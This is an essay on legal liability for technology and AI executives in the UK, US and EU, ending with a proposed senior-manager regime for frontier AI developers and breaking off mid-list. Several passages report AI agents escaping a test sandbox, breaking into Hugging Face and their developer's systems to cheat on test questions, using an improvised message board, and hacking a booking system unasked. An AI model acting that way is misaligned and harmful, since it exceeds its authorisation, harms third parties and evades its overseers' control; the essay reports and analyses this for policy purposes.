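The UK began extending personal liability from finance to technology companies with the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires social media and search companies to tackle illegal content and protect children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces these duties. The Act's penalties for individuals are criminal, but they apply mainly when a company withholds information from Ofcom or defies one of its orders. An executive does not commit an offence under the Act just because the company's service harms someone.

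### Withholding information and defying orders

Ofcom can send a company an information notice, for instance to ask how many children use its service, and can require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure that it complies. Under section 110 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the named manager commits an offence if the company fails to comply and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. Prosecutors must prove both points beyond reasonable doubt.

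Other information offences include knowingly or recklessly giving Ofcom false information, destroying documents, and encrypting information so that Ofcom cannot understand it. As Kangs Solicitors explains, someone who fails to comply with a notice has a defence if it was not reasonably practicable to comply at the time and they have since taken all reasonable steps to comply.

The naming requirement resembles the Senior Managers Regime on a much smaller scale. A technology company names someone only when Ofcom asks it to in a notice, and that person is responsible only for the company's reply to that notice.

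The other main offence concerns confirmation decisions, which Ofcom issues when it concludes that a company has broken its duties. The decision can order the company to take particular steps. Under the 2023 Act, a company commits a crime if it fails without reasonable excuse to take certain required steps that protect children or deal with child sexual abuse material.

An executive can then be guilty of the company's offence. RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* explains that this requires the "consent, connivance or neglect" of a company officer. Roughly, an officer connives by knowing about the offence and letting it happen, and neglects a duty by failing to do something the job required. Health and safety law has used this formula since 1974, and it does not come from banking regulation.

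Parliament considered broader liability than it enacted. According to Global Partners Digital (2023), the government asked in 2019 whether to introduce criminal sanctions for individual managers, but noted that it would be hard to specify which roles they should cover. The bill at first made managers liable only for information offences. In January 2023, Conservative MPs backed an amendment to make senior managers criminally liable when their companies failed in their duties to protect children. They withdrew it after the government promised a narrower offence, which in the final Act applies only if the company has first defied a decision by Ofcom.

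It is unclear whether prosecutors have charged any executive under these provisions. Reviews of online safety law by the law firms Kingsley Napley and Osborne Clarke, from May and June 2026, mention no such case, but neither was meant to list prosecutions.

### Intimate images and the 48-hour deadline

In February 2026 the government announced that platforms would have to remove intimate images shared without consent, and do so within 48 hours of a report. The End Violence Against Women Coalition (2026), which had campaigned for the change, said platforms that failed to act could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide revenue or lose access to the UK market. Lord Hanson explained in March that the government's first draft relied on these existing powers (Hanson, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*).

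After pressure in the House of Lords, led by Baroness Owen, the government added a criminal offence in April. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, told the Lords that senior executives "could be personally criminally liable for the failure". The text of the offence, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), applies to "a person to whom a confirmation decision is given", which will normally be the company, and does not mention executives. Prosecutors would usually have to prosecute an executive under the rule on consent, connivance and neglect.

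The offence became law in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, so executives are exposed to criminal liability. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) confirms that this liability begins only once a company has failed, without reasonable excuse, to do what Ofcom ordered. Missing the 48-hour deadline is not itself a crime, and one late removal would not necessarily breach the 48-hour duty, which is to run proportionate systems designed to remove reported images in time. The duty does not apply if the company considers that the image is not intimate, or that the person reporting it is neither its subject nor someone acting for the subject.

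Kingsley Napley says the Act takes effect on 29 June 2026. But many of its provisions need a separate order from ministers to start, and the 48-hour duty may be one of them.

The Act also lets police order a platform to remove illegal content about knives and other weapons within 48 hours. According to a UK Parliament explanation of the scheme, the company can face a civil penalty of up to £60,000, and an executive it has designated in the UK can face one of up to £10,000. That is a small sum for a senior executive, but the police know from the start whom to penalise and do not have to prove a crime.

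### Company guilt and manager guilt

Section 250 of the same Act also refers to senior managers, but it makes a company guilty of a crime that one of its senior managers commits. The Online Safety Act does the reverse, making a manager guilty of the company's offence.

| | Company guilty of a manager's crime | Manager guilty of the company's crime |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 250 | Online Safety Act 2023, section 202 |
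| Who commits the first offence | A senior manager | The company |
| Required connection | The manager acted within their actual or apparent authority | The officer consented, connived or was neglectful |
| Offences covered | Any UK offence | The company's offences under the Act |

Courts traditionally convicted a company of most serious crimes only if the offender was its "directing mind and will", typically someone at board level. A 2023 law relaxed this test for economic crimes such as fraud. According to Willkie's *Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), section 250 extends the relaxed test to every kind of offence, including computer misuse and breaches of data protection law.

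Criminal law defines a senior manager more broadly than banking regulation does. Clifford Chance's *Major changes to corporate criminal liability in the UK* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers anyone who "plays a significant role" in managing, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. The head of a trading desk would probably qualify. When Clifford Chance wrote in February, prosecutors had not used the 2023 version in any publicised case, so its limits were untested.

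Suppose the head of data at an AI company in London uses a stolen password to enter a rival's servers and copy its training data. This is a computer misuse offence, and under section 250 the company is probably guilty too, because collecting data was part of the head of data's job. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it had trained its staff and banned hacking. A chief executive who knew nothing about it is not guilty of anything. If a junior engineer had stolen the data without any senior manager's involvement, section 250 would not apply.

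Section 250 does not increase the penalty that the head of data faces. It gives the company a stronger reason to supervise its managers, but the shareholders pay any fine the company receives.

Suppose a woman reports a fake nude image of herself to a social media platform, which takes nine days to remove it. Ofcom finds that nobody reads such reports at weekends, and in January it issues a confirmation decision ordering the company to fix this by 1 March. The chief operating officer reads the decision and tells staff to wait for the next budget in April. On 1 March, still nobody is reading the reports at weekends.

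Suppose a technology company's chief operating officer knows about an order but chooses not to comply while waiting for a budget. The company has committed an offence unless it has a reasonable excuse, and waiting for a budget is unlikely to be one. Prosecutors would also have strong evidence of the officer's consent or connivance. If the officer had never opened the order, prosecutors could try to prove neglect. They would then have to show that dealing with the order was the officer's job, which would be easier if technology companies had to file statements of responsibilities as banks do.

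If the officer had met the deadline, nobody would have committed this offence, however badly the company had treated people before January. Ofcom could still have fined the company for its earlier failures.

### Objections to section 250

Law firms that advise companies have objected to section 250. In *Corporate criminal liability*, written while the bill was before Parliament, Slaughter and May complains that a company can be guilty even if the manager did not mean to benefit it and the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent the crime. The firm accepts that the rule may be defensible for business-related offences but considers it much less fair for personal offences such as harassment, which might count as company crimes if they happened at work.

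Baker McKenzie's *The new senior manager test* (2026) adds that deferred prosecution agreements will not be available for many of the offences. Under such an agreement, a company avoids conviction by meeting conditions such as paying a penalty. Without that option, prosecutors must either prosecute the company or drop the case, and a company that discovers a manager's crime has less reason to report it.

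Despite these objections, Section 250 went through Parliament "quietly and completely unchanged", according to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and took effect on 29 June. Baker McKenzie advises companies to work out which staff count as senior managers, consider what crimes they could commit at work, and train them accordingly. These steps might prevent some offences, but they would not give the company a defence if one occurred.

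The number of companies that have followed such advice is not public. The chatbot company Character.AI restricted its service to adults, but Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, attributed this to the death of Sewell Setzer, an American boy who had used its chatbot, rather than to any criminal law.

### The chatbot offences that Parliament rejected

Kidron cited Setzer's death in arguing for new offences covering chatbots. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), a chatbot falls entirely outside the Online Safety Act if users can interact only with the chatbot itself and it neither searches multiple websites or databases nor generates pornography.

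On 18 March 2026 the Lords voted 203 to 148 for the first of Kidron's amendments, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). It would have made it a crime to create or supply a chatbot that produced content promoting terrorism or violence, or that helped someone choose targets. A companion amendment covered chatbots that produced any illegal content, exposed children to harmful material, misled them into thinking they were talking to a human, or used exploitative design to keep them engaged. The maximum sentence was five years in prison.

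The amendments would also have made it an offence to supply a chatbot without assessing these risks. Directors and managers would have been guilty of their company's offence if they had consented to or connived at it. A defendant could have avoided conviction by proving that they had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users a way to report harmful content.

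Kidron argued that the police had no perpetrator to pursue when a chatbot harmed a child, and that parents had nowhere to turn. She cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan attacks in the United States. The government proposed instead to give itself the power to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act through regulations. Kidron objected that this power covered only illegal content, so it would miss manipulative designs that broke no law, and that it left enforcement as weak as before. According to Parallel Parliament, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones complained that the government's version "abandons the principle of senior management liability".

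Ministers said they shared Kidron's aim but wanted a more enforceable method. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, told MPs that regulation was more effective and proportionate than criminal law, as Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) reports. She said regulation under the Online Safety Act would apply to companies abroad and would cover image generators and AI toys that the amendments missed. The amendments partly addressed the problem of companies abroad by allowing Ofcom to ask a court to restrict a chatbot's business in the UK, but only if its supplier already ran a service regulated under the Act.

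The Commons rejected the amendments. On 16 April the Lords voted 121 to 115 against insisting on them, and Parliament accepted the government's power instead. Ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have published draft regulations by then. If ministers extend the Act's duties to chatbots, they could also extend the offence of defying Ofcom's decisions.

Parliament rejected some offences based on supplying an AI product, but the 2026 Act makes it a crime to make or supply "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images of real people. Osborne Clarke notes that the offence applies to individuals as well as companies. The offence depends on the tool's purpose, and a court can examine how a company designed and advertised it. A general-purpose chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous answers is harder to judge, because its maker did not build it to give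 them.

### Liability for defying an order and liability for harm

Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations a day and produces prohibited content in one of them. Under Kidron's amendments, its supplier would have met the basic terms of the offence every day, even if the chatbot was much safer than its rivals. Almost every case would then have depended on whether the supplier had taken reasonable steps. The supplier would have had to prove that it had, much as bank managers would have had to under the reversed burden of proof that the government dropped in 2015.

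The amendments might also have punished the wrong people. Anyone who "created" the chatbot could have committed the main offence, so an engineer who helped to build it might have faced prosecution. Executives who had not personally created or supplied it would have been liable only if they consented to the offence or connived in it. An executive who carelessly failed to ask about safety tests could have escaped liability, because the amendments left out neglect, which is enough for liability under the Online Safety Act.

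Prosecutors can prove that an executive defied an Ofcom decision much more easily than they can prove that an executive ran a dangerous service. The decision sets out what the company had to do and by when, and an executive who has read it cannot claim ignorance. In the deterrence model, an executive who defies an order therefore faces a much higher chance of a penalty than one who runs a dangerous service. The penalty can include prison, which an employer or insurer cannot serve on the executive's behalf. But many technology executives live abroad, and prosecutors might need to have them extradited to bring them before a UK court.

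Under this approach, an executive can neglect safety until Ofcom issues an order, then avoid the offence by obeying it. A bank regulator, by contrast, can penalise a manager for carelessness that came before any order. Liability for defying orders therefore works best when harm is frequent and visible to Ofcom, as with intimate images. It does little to prevent a one-off disaster, because the order would come too late.

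Kidron's proposed offence of supplying a chatbot without a risk assessment would have applied before any harm occurred, and prosecutors could have proved it by showing that no assessment existed. A superficial assessment might have satisfied the terrorism amendment. The broader amendment required a "suitable and sufficient" assessment and listed what it had to cover, so courts would have had to decide how much testing was enough.

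## What AI laws and bills ask of individual executives

In the UK, prosecutors can charge a technology executive after the company has defied an order from Ofcom. The AI safety laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union impose duties and fines only on frontier developers, so an executive who runs one carelessly faces no penalty under them. At the end of 2026, these executives' personal legal risk comes from older laws, most of which punish lying or deliberate wrongdoing.

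### Duties on the company

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but no named person has to sign it or answer for it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the company.

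New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required each developer to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law.

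Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The duty to have the audit falls on the company, though an audit report could make it harder for an executive to claim ignorance in another case.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice that accompanies the Act is closer to banking rules, because companies that sign it agree to allocate responsibility for the most serious risks within their organisation. For example, the head of research might be responsible for a risk while a chief risk officer monitors it. The Commission can still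 fine only the company if either of them does the job badly.

The American fines are very small for a large developer. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million in less than 11 minutes. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the larger company would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue.

A fine also applies only when the law has been violated. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites an analysis in which Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluded that the new state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

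### The signature that SB 1047 lost

California came close to requiring more of individuals in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Under the July version, a developer would have had to certify each year that it was complying with the bill's safety requirements. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign the certificate under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California.

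Investors and start-up founders objected most loudly. The start-up investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill could send developers to prison for failing to foresee how people would misuse a model. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake would not be a crime.

Wiener nevertheless removed the perjury clause on 15 August 2024, along with other changes that met several of Anthropic's requests, such as dropping a proposed state agency and narrowing the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. He said that opponents had misrepresented the clause and that a civil penalty would deter lying well enough. A senior officer would still have had to sign a statement of compliance, but not under penalty of perjury. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models by their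 size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. The next year, Wiener's SB 53 dropped the signature requirement as well.

The perjury clause would have covered less conduct than its critics feared. A prosecutor would have had to prove that the officer knew the certificate was false, and "we took reasonable care" is a hard statement to prove false. Prosecutors have had similar difficulty with the American law on company accounts. Since 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies have had to certify their accounts, and an executive who wilfully certifies false ones can go to prison for up to 20 years. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under that law, denied knowing about a $2.7 billion fraud. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty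 to taking part.

Requiring an officer to sign can still be useful before anything goes wrong. The officer has a reason to ask colleagues for evidence before signing, and a safety researcher who disagrees knows whom to tell. These benefits do not depend much on whether the penalty for lying is prison or a fine.

### Lying to investors and officials

Existing law protects investors from dishonest executives much better than it protects the public from careless ones. Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a private company whose blood tests did not work as promised. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the counts that concerned patients, and the judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

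The head of a frontier developer could face a similar case for telling investors that a model had passed safety tests it had failed. Telling a federal agency the same thing could also lead to prosecution, because knowingly and wilfully making a false statement to the federal government on a material matter carries up to five years in prison. An executive who says nothing, or who honestly describes a reckless plan, commits neither crime.

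Directors and officers also owe duties to the company itself. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and Delaware courts can hold directors liable if they don't try to set up a system for overseeing the company's main risks, or if they knowingly ignore warnings from that system. In 2019 the state's supreme court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had killed three people, because the board had no process for monitoring food safety. But shareholders have to prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving carelessness, and any damages go to the company. When Boeing's directors settled a similar case in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX, insurers paid the whole $237.5 million.

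Victims can sue an executive directly if they can show that the executive personally took part in the wrong. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Companies usually indemnify their executives for the cost of such suits.

### Hacking without a hacker

Hacking, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is the federal crime that AI agents have most obviously come close to committing. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the reports on the July breach, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. But no employee had told the agents to break in, and prosecutors have to prove that a defendant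 knew at the time about the facts that made the access unauthorised.

Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed, arguing that after a second or third breach, a developer can no longer say it did not know its agents could do this.

Kajunju's argument is stronger against a company than against its chief executive, who may know that agents sometimes escape from tests without knowing that one is currently inside someone else's server. An executive who received an alert about a break-in and let the test continue would be at much greater legal risk.

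The problem extends to the people who use agents. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent for a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else, although the user had not asked for a hack and the developer did not know about the class. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that nobody might be liable under current law when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026).

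### The federal proposals of 2026

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Members of Congress have proposed several changes to the law, two of which could send individuals to prison.

The harsher of these is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency wrote safety rules. Anyone who broke or tried to evade the ban or the pause could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare these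 penalties with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The bill punishes training a large model during a pause, whether or not it causes a disaster, so a low chance of disaster does not weaken the threat of punishment. Violations are also less open to dispute than negligence, because regulators can see whether a company is training such a model.

The definition of superintelligence is much less clear. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Some prosecutors might argue that existing models already qualify. The penalty also applies to any "person", which could include a junior engineer as well as the chief executive who ordered the work.

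The sponsors present the ban partly as a way to enforce the industry's own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would halt or delay development if they could not make it safe. Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September with support from several employees of AI companies. It is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

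The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, addresses the gap in the hacking law. 葉 (2026) describes it most fully in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it had no reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil suits from the federal government or a state.

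The developers of all the leading models know that their models can hack, so a case against a developer would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. It would not require finding a human who intended the break-in.

It is less clear that the bill would reach executives. Murphy said they could even face jail, but the offences, as 葉 describes them, apply to "operators" and "developers", and a developer is normally a company. Unless the bill makes officers liable for the company's offence, as the UK's Online Safety Act does, prosecutors would probably have to show that an executive had aided the offence or conspired to commit it. Both usually require intent, so an executive who had only refused to pay for better safeguards might escape liability.

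Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later of plans to introduce it. Hawley's release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that they "announced" it.

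The other bills are aimed at companies. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers and hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary describes a 2025 bill that would apply product liability law to AI systems, so people could sue over a defective design or a missing warning. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte have also introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits.

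Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to shut down or restrict a dangerous model. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* puts the maximum penalty at $20 million per violation. A company with $50 billion of annual revenue earns that in three and a half hours, so it might find it cheaper to pay than to switch off its best model. The threat of prison for an executive who defied the order, as in the UK, would give that executive a personal reason to comply.

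| Proposal | Who could be liable | Is fault required? | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any person or company | Breaking or trying to evade the ban or pause | Unveiled 23 September 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents | Yes | Announced 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | No | Draft released October 2026 |
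| AI LEAD Act | Developers | Depends on the claim | Proposed in 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Frontier developers | Violating the act | Introduced in the House in 2026 |

### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of several of the largest AI companies signed the voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised internal risk controls, independent audits and board-level oversight of safety. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

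The accord could still matter in court. Ohm told the senators that the Federal Trade Commission could use its power over unfair and deceptive practices against AI developers. If a company advertised its promise of independent audits and then skipped the audits, the Commission would have a fairly simple case that the company had deceived customers. An executive who repeated the promise to investors while knowing it was false would risk a fraud charge. Neither case would require proof that a model had harmed anybody. But a company that kept the promise badly, with superficial audits and an inattentive board, would be much harder to pursue.

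Ten days later the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents and repair any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stanciuc reports.

### The case for personal liability

Giorgos Tsetis, co-founder of the hair supplement company Nutrafol, invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI. In *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues that the leaders of these companies can make billions from decisions that endanger everyone else, but risk nothing personally if they are wrong. He describes a fine on the company as "just another line item".

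Tsetis's best argument is that personal accountability makes managers worry about what a safety checklist leaves out and want to hear about problems early. It also gives them a reason to delay a product even when releasing it would be profitable. He has invested in the industry, so he benefits if it succeeds, and he believes that accountability would earn it the public's trust. But he could also lose money if stricter liability reduced the companies' value.

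American law on food, medicines and supplements already works this way. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, because there were rats in one of its warehouses. Park had told subordinates to deal with the problem, and the government did not have to prove that he meant any harm. Slabe explains that an officer has a defence only if he was powerless to prevent the violation. Park's fine was $250, but courts have since used the same doctrine to imprison executives. Two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, received three months each after a salmonella outbreak in 2010.

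Tsetis asks for less than this. He would penalise leaders who release a system they know poses serious risks, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems. He takes no position on whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

Limiting liability to risks that executives knew about protects honest ones, but it also weakens the argument about attention. Each written warning adds to a chief executive's legal danger, and their lawyers may advise colleagues to stop writing them. The UK's duty of responsibility avoids this because liability depends on what a competent manager would have done. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, proposed a similar solution in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would make executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence as well as wilful misconduct,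 which could cover a leader who deliberately avoided learning about risks. The worst cases would carry criminal penalties.

Another objection is that personal liability may change who takes the job. The most cautious people may refuse it, while someone certain that the technology is safe will accept the risk, perhaps for higher pay. That person is also the least likely to respond to the threat of a penalty.

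### The case for making the company pay

Weil would make the company strictly liable, so that it pays for the harm its AI does however careful it was. He compares frontier AI development to keeping wild animals, for which the law already imposes strict liability. Under this rule, nobody has to decide which executive was responsible or what reasonable care meant for a system that no one had built before. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can also pay for far more harm than any individual.

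Company liability also costs some leaders their own money. A founder who owns 5% of a developer loses roughly $500 million when the company has to pay $10 billion. That is hundreds of times the £1.1 million fine that Jes Staley owed at the end of his case. This partly addresses Tsetis's complaint, at least for leaders who own a lot of shares.

Liability does not help with a disaster that costs more than the company can pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes adding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been far worse. Suppose releasing a model brings a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage, and a one-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million, but no court could collect $10 trillion from the developer if it happened.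 If courts instead added $10 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the expected cost of those damages would also be $100 million, and the developer would have a reason to prevent both.

American courts may not allow this. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 100 times the damages. The method also fails if the first accident is the catastrophe. Aguirre would combine strict liability for the company with personal liability for the people who run it.

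Slabe supports strict liability for compensation but also wants a criminal offence, because under strict liability damages can be awarded without a finding that anyone did wrong. A company would be guilty if an AI system it had developed and deployed, even only internally, caused harm above a set threshold, unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Parliament dropped a similar reversal of the burden of proof for British bank managers, but the objection to reversing it is weaker for a company, which cannot go to prison and holds most of the evidence. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes that the prospect of a public trial of their safeguards would make companies more careful. Whether a chief executive would worry about such a trial depends on whether the board would blame them for the result.

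### The case for protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who worked in the Trump White House in 2025, proposes reducing AI developers' liability in exchange for oversight. Under the plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), governments would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Certification would be optional, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

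Ball's strongest point is that courts set standards slowly and after the damage is done. A developer sued in several states may get different verdicts from different juries about a model it retired years earlier. A specialist body could examine a model before release and revise its standards every few months. Executives would also know in advance what they had to do. British managers have been asking the FCA for that clarity.

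Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Before 2008, the banks that packaged mortgages into bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the top-rated bonds failed. Ball would let the government revoke a lax certifier's licence, and the developers it had certified would then lose their protection. That gives developers some reason to avoid a lax certifier, provided the government acts before the harm occurs.

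The protection Ball describes would not have applied to the July breach, because no customer had misused anything. OpenAI was running the agents itself.

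## A senior manager regime applied to a frontier AI developer

Under the AI safety laws in force in 2026, no OpenAI executive had to answer personally for the test that led to the July breach. The regime set out here would change that. It combines parts of the banking rules with a few additions, and no government has proposed it in this form.

### Five named responsibilities

A frontier developer would have to assign five responsibilities, each to the most senior executive who manages that area. It would file a statement of responsibilities for each executive with a specialist supervisor.

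| Responsibility | Decisions the manager owns | Example of a reasonable step |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Starting, pausing and restarting training runs; choosing what training rewards | Check whether training is rewarding models for cheating |
| Release | Which customers get a model, and with what safeguards | Confirm that the required tests are finished and the results are within the limits |
| Security | Isolating test environments; protecting models and passwords | Hire outsiders to attack an isolated environment before a powerful model runs in it |
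| Internal use | Every use of a model inside the company apart from training, including safety tests | Monitor the model and decide in advance what would stop a test |
| Incident reporting | Getting warnings to people who can act; telling victims and authorities | Make sure a warning seen by one team reaches the others |

The chief executive would be accountable for giving these managers enough staff and authority, and for any activity that the five statements do not cover. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* uses a similar division, with separate controls for research, internal deployment, external deployment and incident response.

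OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns legal responsibility to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the European code. Several senior officers can propose changes to the framework, and a board committee reviews the important ones, but the framework does not make any officer answerable for a particular risk.

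Managers would have to take reasonable steps to ensure that the company follows its published safety framework in their area. If the framework requires a test before release and the company skips it, the supervisor would not have to argue that the test was worthwhile. As in the UK, the supervisor would have to prove fault without using hindsight, and the company could not indemnify the manager.

A company that writes its own framework could respond to personal liability by promising less. OpenAI's framework is already open to interpretation. The company uses a "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and the framework covers internally used models only "in some cases". The supervisor would therefore set minimum contents, such as a list of tests, the results that must stop a release, and the same protections for models that are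 never released. Managers would also remain liable for carelessness that any competent person in the job would have avoided.

Each manager would place 20% of their shares in the company in escrow with an independent trustee for five years. They could not sell those shares, borrow against them or insure their value. If the supervisor proved a breach, it could order the trustee to transfer some or all of the shares to a public fund for victims. Cancelling the shares instead would raise the value of all remaining shares, including the manager's.

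### Penalties for a disaster and for a skipped test

Suppose a founder would gain $2 billion by releasing a model early, the release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and half of such disasters lead to a penalty. In the deterrence model, the expected gain is 99% of $2 billion, or $1.98 billion. The chance of both a disaster and a penalty is 0.5%, so only a penalty above $396 billion would deter the founder. Even if every disaster led to a penalty, the penalty would have to exceed $198 billion.

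Suppose skipping a required test saves the founder $20 million, and the supervisor catches half of all skipped tests. Any penalty above $40 million would deter the founder, even if the founder is certain that the model is safe.

The second penalty is 9,900 times smaller than the first. The smaller gain accounts for a factor of 100, and punishing the founder without waiting for a disaster accounts for a further factor of 99. If skipping the test would bring in the whole $2 billion, for example by beating a rival to market, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion.

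| Founder's gain from skipping the test | Penalty needed if the supervisor catches half | Penalty needed if it catches one in ten | Penalty needed if it catches one in fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $40 million | $200 million | $1 billion |
| $200 million | $400 million | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| $2 billion | $4 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion |

These figures depend on inspection, because a supervisor who relies on what the company chooses to report will miss most skipped tests. They also depend on clear rules. If the supervisor catches half of all skipped tests but a tribunal upholds only one case in five because the rules were vague, the chance of a penalty falls to one in ten.

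A penalty for skipping a test prevents disasters only if the test can identify dangerous models. If it identifies half of them and the company acts on the results, the 1% risk falls to 0.5%. If it identifies none, the risk stays at 1% even if the founder complies. Penalties for outcomes would cover dangers that nobody thought to test for, but they would have to be impossibly large.

Because the penalty is held in shares, it grows with the founder's wealth. If the escrow holds 20% of a founder's shares and the founder has a 50% chance of losing all of it, the expected loss is 10% of their holding. Breaking a rule would then benefit the founder financially only if it raised the share price by more than roughly 10%. But a supervisor would be very unlikely to take the whole escrow for one missed test.

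### The Hugging Face breach under this regime

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when some of them escaped from their isolated environment. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat on test questions they could not solve. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems.

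OpenAI had several warnings:

- In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
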